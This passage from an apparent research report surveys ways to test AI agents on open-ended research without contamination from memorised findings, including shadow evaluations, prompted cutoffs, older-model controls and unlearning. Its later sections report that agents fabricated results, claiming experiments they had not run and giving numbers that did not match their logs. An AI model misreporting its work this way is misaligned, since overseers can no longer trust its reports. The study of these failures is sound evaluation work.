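| An instruction to ignore later knowledge | Nothing, reliably | Any published finding | Scores that still include memory |
| An older model | Anything published after its cutoff, unless it can search | Grows every month | Says little about current models |
| A model trained on text up to a chosen date | Anything published after that date, unless it can search | Possibly years of findings | A separate training run |
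| Removing a finding from a trained model | The finding, if the removal works | Any published finding, in principle | Access to the model's weights, and checks for every finding |
| Open problems with checkable answers | The answer, because nobody has it | Mostly mathematics and algorithms | Leaves out most empirical research |

Unpublished findings and open problems also stop the agent from looking up the answer, since it isn't on the web. The evaluator still has to restrict the agent's searches when using the other four alternatives.

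### Unpublished findings

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public and the paper's authors grade what it writes.

If a finding is still private on the day of the test, no model could have learned it from public text, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the model's training cutoff. This holds even if the developer publishes no cutoff or has updated the model without saying so. The authors know whether they have posted a preprint or given a talk, but they may not know that another team has published the same result, so the evaluator should still search for the finding. A draft could also leak if the authors edited it with a chatbot whose developer trains on users' conversations.

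Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other, which they call the TabPFN paper, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ from the data such a model was given to learn from. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and they helped set the budgets.

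Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with the agent software OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional GPU credits, and open web access. The authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
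| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents dropped them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it decided to argue that the kind of detector it wanted could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the reasoning "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

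These grades differ from a rediscovery score because a reviewer can reward a sound answer that doesn't match the original paper's, and can mark down a correct one for poor writing. An evaluator could get both measures by having the authors list their findings before the run, then scoring the agent's claims against that list as well.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, to check whether OpenClaw or the model had caused the failure. The new agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset whose data had shifted, but its experiments were again too small, and it made no novel contribution. The Claude agents had spent too little, using less than half their credits, while this one spent too quickly, using up its $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. The repeat makes it less likely that one model or one piece of software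 explains the TabPFN result, but they ran no such check on the personas question.

### The price of a shadow evaluation

Authors have to share an unpublished question and spend days reviewing the result. A set of 25 papers, the size of *BioStudyBench*, would need 25 willing teams and up to $75,000 in model credits, not including the cost of running the experiments.

The authors also know that an AI wrote the paper, and they may prefer their own approach to the question. Either could bias them, but bias seems unlikely to explain rejections this clear. The agents' AI reviewer raised many of the same problems and never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. This is only modest support, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same.

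Two papers say little about how often agents fail. The Wilson interval for no acceptances out of two runs from 0% to 66%.

A task also loses its main advantage once the paper appears. The personas paper is now public, so a later model may have read its finding, and any agent with web access could look it up. The TabPFN paper was still private when Kirgis and colleagues published, so they withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for that task. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the grading until the paper is public and the task has lost that advantage.

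A study by Ahmed and colleagues, which Kirgis and colleagues cite, did not need the original authors to take part. Its agents worked on natural science questions from papers already in print, and other experts compared the results. This makes recruitment easier but brings back the problems of contamination and search leaks.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 on more papers. In their post about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they say they intend to run shadow evaluations regularly. No later round seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the published scores are for models that newer ones have since replaced.

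### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The easiest alternative is to tell the model to answer as if its training had ended before the finding appeared. If the instruction worked, any published finding could be used.

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt can make a model answer as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date. They used three kinds of question. Some asked directly about a fact that had changed, such as who the US president is, some asked for the meaning of a word that had acquired a new one, and some asked about something that a later event had affected. For example, a model prompted to answer as if its knowledge ended in 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 hadn't happened yet.

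Three models without special training in reasoning passed about 82.5% of the tests on facts and 70% of those on word meanings, but only 19.2% of those on indirect effects. The tests on indirect effects are the closest to a rediscovery test, in which the agent has to choose experiments and interpret data without being influenced by a result that the question doesn't mention.

Two reasoning models did better on the indirect-effect questions. DeepSeek-R1 passed 70–72% of them, and OpenAI's o3 passed 48–53%. A model passes a fact or indirect-effect question if its answer changes after the instruction, which doesn't prove that it has stopped using the later knowledge.

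Better prompt wording also helps models keep to a pretended cutoff. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models first restate the cutoff, then recall relevant facts from before it. On the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers under the cutoff from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it to think step by step instead lowered the rate from 50.5% to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events.

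The pass rates depend heavily on the questions. With the same basic instruction and the same measure, GPT-4o passed 14% of the indirect questions in the study by Gao and colleagues and 57% in the one by Asai and colleagues. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models could answer without a cutoff. An evaluator therefore can't use a pass rate from one of these tests to correct a rediscovery score.

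### How much memory remains after the instruction?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, compared pretended ignorance with real ignorance. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no forecasting questions, some settled before all the models' training cutoffs and the rest after. By default, the models forecast the earlier events much better. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of that advantage.

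The later questions might have been harder, so they also looked at events from the last quarter of 2024, which came before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek's average Brier score on these was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that were new to both models, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, at 0.23 against 0.21. DeepSeek therefore did better only on events whose outcomes could have been in its training data.

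Reading the models' reasoning didn't expose the problem. Among reasoning models, 98.8% of the explanations contained no information from after the pretended cutoff, yet these models kept a larger advantage on the earlier questions than non-reasoning models did (0.097 against 0.067). An evaluator who checks an agent's log for mentions of the source paper could miss the same kind of influence.

In the *ExAnte* test described earlier, Liu and colleagues asked models for computer-science papers from before a given date, and the models often listed later ones. Explicitly telling the models not to use later information raised the leakage rate from 82% to 86% for GPT-4o and from 66% to 81% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every model's leakage rate was at least 38% under all five ways of asking.

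The instruction can also damage the answers. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for share prices a year ahead, the instruction cut its leakage rate from 87% to 7%, but the average distance between its forecasts and those of human analysts rose from 72 to 491. If a research agent responded the same way, its score could fall because it had become worse at the task rather than because it had stopped using memory.

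Current models may follow such instructions better than these older ones. The main difficulty, though, is that a model learns facts from text that often carries no date, and it can't inspect its training to find out which of its expectations came from a particular paper. If an evaluator tells an agent to ignore everything published after June 2023 and gives it the "Lost in the Middle" question, the agent can avoid citing the paper, but it may still think of testing the middle of the input because it has read that the middle matters.

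### Older models as test subjects and controls

A model with an earlier cutoff needs no instruction, because the later findings are not in its training data. The pool of usable findings also grows every month, according to the estimates in *BioStudyBench*. The drawback is that the score measures the older model. In *BioStudyBench*, the model with the earliest cutoff also scored lowest.

Older models are more useful as controls. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write research proposals from literature published up to the end of 2025. They then measured how much of the content of papers from January to August 2026 the proposals matched, including the problem, approach and research plan. Two of the models, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, finished training before 2026 and can't have read those papers. The paper reports that models trained before 2026 matched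 more of the human ideas than later models.

The table shows the idea-matching scores of these two models and one newer model when agents could read one another's proposals. The last row shows how well the human papers match one another.

| Source of ideas | Could it have read the 2026 papers? | Machine-learning systems | Code generation | World models | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
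| Llama 4 Scout | No | 5.95% | 3.72% | 3.94% | 3.32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 2.30% | 1.81% | 2.41% | 3.17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Possibly | 2.32% | 1.85% | 3.87% | 2.28% |
| Human papers | | 13.56% | 11.25% | 13.87% | 10.53% |

Here the older models' advantage comes mainly from Llama. Haiku and Gemini are nearly equal in two fields, and each leads in one of the others. The scores show no sign that having read the papers helped. But the models differ in much more than their cutoffs, so a difference in ability could hide a small benefit from memory.

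An older model can also show how often a memory check gives a false alarm. The forum post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized a paper on AI alignment. A commenter pointed out that Haiku came out in October 2025, two months before the paper. The post's author then gave several models only the titles of papers and asked who wrote them. Three models named four of one paper's five authors, but those four had written a well-known earlier paper on the same subject, so the models could have guessed.

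The commenter suggested asking a newer model for details of the paper's contents and using the guesses of a model with an earlier cutoff as a baseline. If the newer model gets no more details right than the older one, the evaluator has no evidence that it remembers the paper. A much higher score could come from memory or from better guessing.

### Models trained only on text up to a chosen date

A developer could instead train a model on text from before a chosen date. If the text stopped at the end of 2023 and the task set closed in November 2026, the window would cover 35 months. At the yield of Wang and colleagues' machine-learning set, that would supply about 44 tasks, compared with 6 for Claude Fable 5.1.

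The safest way to date the text is by the day someone saved a copy. A page saved in 2023 can't describe a finding from 2025, but a page that gives 2023 as its publication date may include later edits. Cheng and colleagues found that a new collection of web pages contains plenty of old text, so some pages collected late may still be usable, but the developer would need an earlier saved copy of each page to be sure. Later findings can also enter during post-training if a newer model writes the practice problems or rates the answers.

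Some models already come close to this design. OLMo 2's training data is public, so an evaluator can search it for a finding instead of relying on a date. Zhang and colleagues used the model to trace answers back to training documents. However, OLMo 2 is much weaker than the leading models, and its developers didn't set its cutoff for this purpose.

A pair of models that differ only in their final months of training text would be the most informative version. The developer would save a copy of the model before training it on that text, then give both versions the same post-training. Testing both on the same findings would show how much exposure to those findings raises the score, without the differences in difficulty that weakened the earlier before-and-after comparisons. Probably only a company or laboratory that trains large models could do this, and there is little direct evidence yet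 on how well a date-limited model does research.

An approach that takes less compute is to train an existing model further on dated text. Asai and colleagues note that such training improves a model's sense of time but requires access to the model's internals. The training also doesn't remove what the model has already learned.

### Removing a finding from a trained model

Unlearning methods remove specific information from a trained model. Researchers developed them mainly to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes using them for rediscovery tests. The evaluator would choose a known result, remove it from the model and test whether the model can derive it again.

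Removal has to cover the result's whole "forget-closure", which Yang defines to include its usual wording, paraphrases, intermediate results that imply it, and chains of facts from which the model could reconstruct it. For a first trial, Yang suggests a mid-level theorem or a well-known method of searching text, because a computer can check the new proof or program.

The evaluator would then have to show that the removal worked. Yang recommends asking about the finding in different words, examining the model's internal activity for traces of it, and trying to restore it with a little extra training. The evaluator would also need a separate test of whether the model had kept its other abilities.

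This is a proposal without experiments, and the studies that Yang cites give reasons to doubt that it would work. Models can often reconstruct a removed fact from related ones, and a few more training examples or a different prompt can bring it back. Some methods leave the fact in the model and only stop the model from outputting it.

Even if removal worked perfectly, the results would be hard to interpret, because deriving a finding requires background knowledge and some of that knowledge may be in the forget-closure. If the evaluator removes too little, the model may succeed partly from memory, and if they remove too much, it may fail only because it has lost knowledge that the original researchers had. For "Lost in the Middle", the evaluator would have to decide whether to remove the general idea that models use some parts of their input better than others. Every finding would require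 a similar decision, and only people with access to the model's weights could carry it out.

### Open problems that a computer can check

Evaluators can use unsolved problems instead, because no model's training data can contain the solutions. They don't need a reference answer as long as they can recognize a correct solution.

In mathematics, someone can write a theorem in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean. The agent then writes a proof in that language, and the program checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. The evaluator must also make sure the formal statement expresses the intended problem, since the agent could otherwise prove something easier. For some problems in algorithms, a program can check a proposed construction directly.

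Agents can now pass tests that use open problems, since AI systems solved several in 2026. Solving one is strong evidence of discovery because the agent had no full answer to copy, though it may have used published partial results, as a human mathematician would. The evaluator should still check that a solution hadn't already appeared in an obscure paper.

A failure on an open problem is harder to interpret than a failure on a rediscovery task, where the evaluator knows that at least one team found an answer with the methods of the time. An open problem may be far too hard for anyone to solve, or its statement may be false. Success rates also depend on which problems the developer attempted. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point about AI-written papers, since a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. A useful test would fix the list of problems in advance and report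 every attempt. Once someone publishes a solution, the problem can no longer be used as an open one.

### Why most machine-learning findings lack such a checker

A computer can check parts of an empirical finding. For the "Lost in the Middle" run described earlier, it could repeat the calculations and confirm the accuracy at each position. But the conclusion that models make poor use of the middle of long inputs also applies to questions, documents and models that the agent didn't test. Calculations on the agent's results can't confirm that its sample was broad enough or that the agent had ruled out other explanations.

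Some machine-learning problems have a clear measure of success, such as the time taken to train a model to a fixed accuracy. Kirgis and colleagues report in their survey of earlier work that agents have beaten human baselines on several of these problems. But because the metric is given, these tests don't require the agent to choose what to measure.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to make such questions gradable with conditions written by experts. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in physics, chemistry, materials science and related fields. About half were exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists set out what a successful paper would have to establish, and the agents received these conditions before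 they started. The agents could use the web because the scientists knew of no published answers.

None of the 135 papers from nine agents in *Into the Unknown* met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers inconsistent with its logs. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting in their main runs, where the lead agents caught five cases of false or misrepresented results from their helpers. The results may differ partly because the check in *Into the Unknown* was strict, and a paper failed if it failed any single item.

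The conditions make grading easier to repeat, but they don't provide the certainty of a proof checker. An AI model drafted them from the scientists' answers, and the scientists then made 112 edits. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, graded the papers and was also one of the agents tested. It passed the integrity check most often, on 11 of its 15 papers, so human experts should recheck that result before anyone uses it to rank the models.
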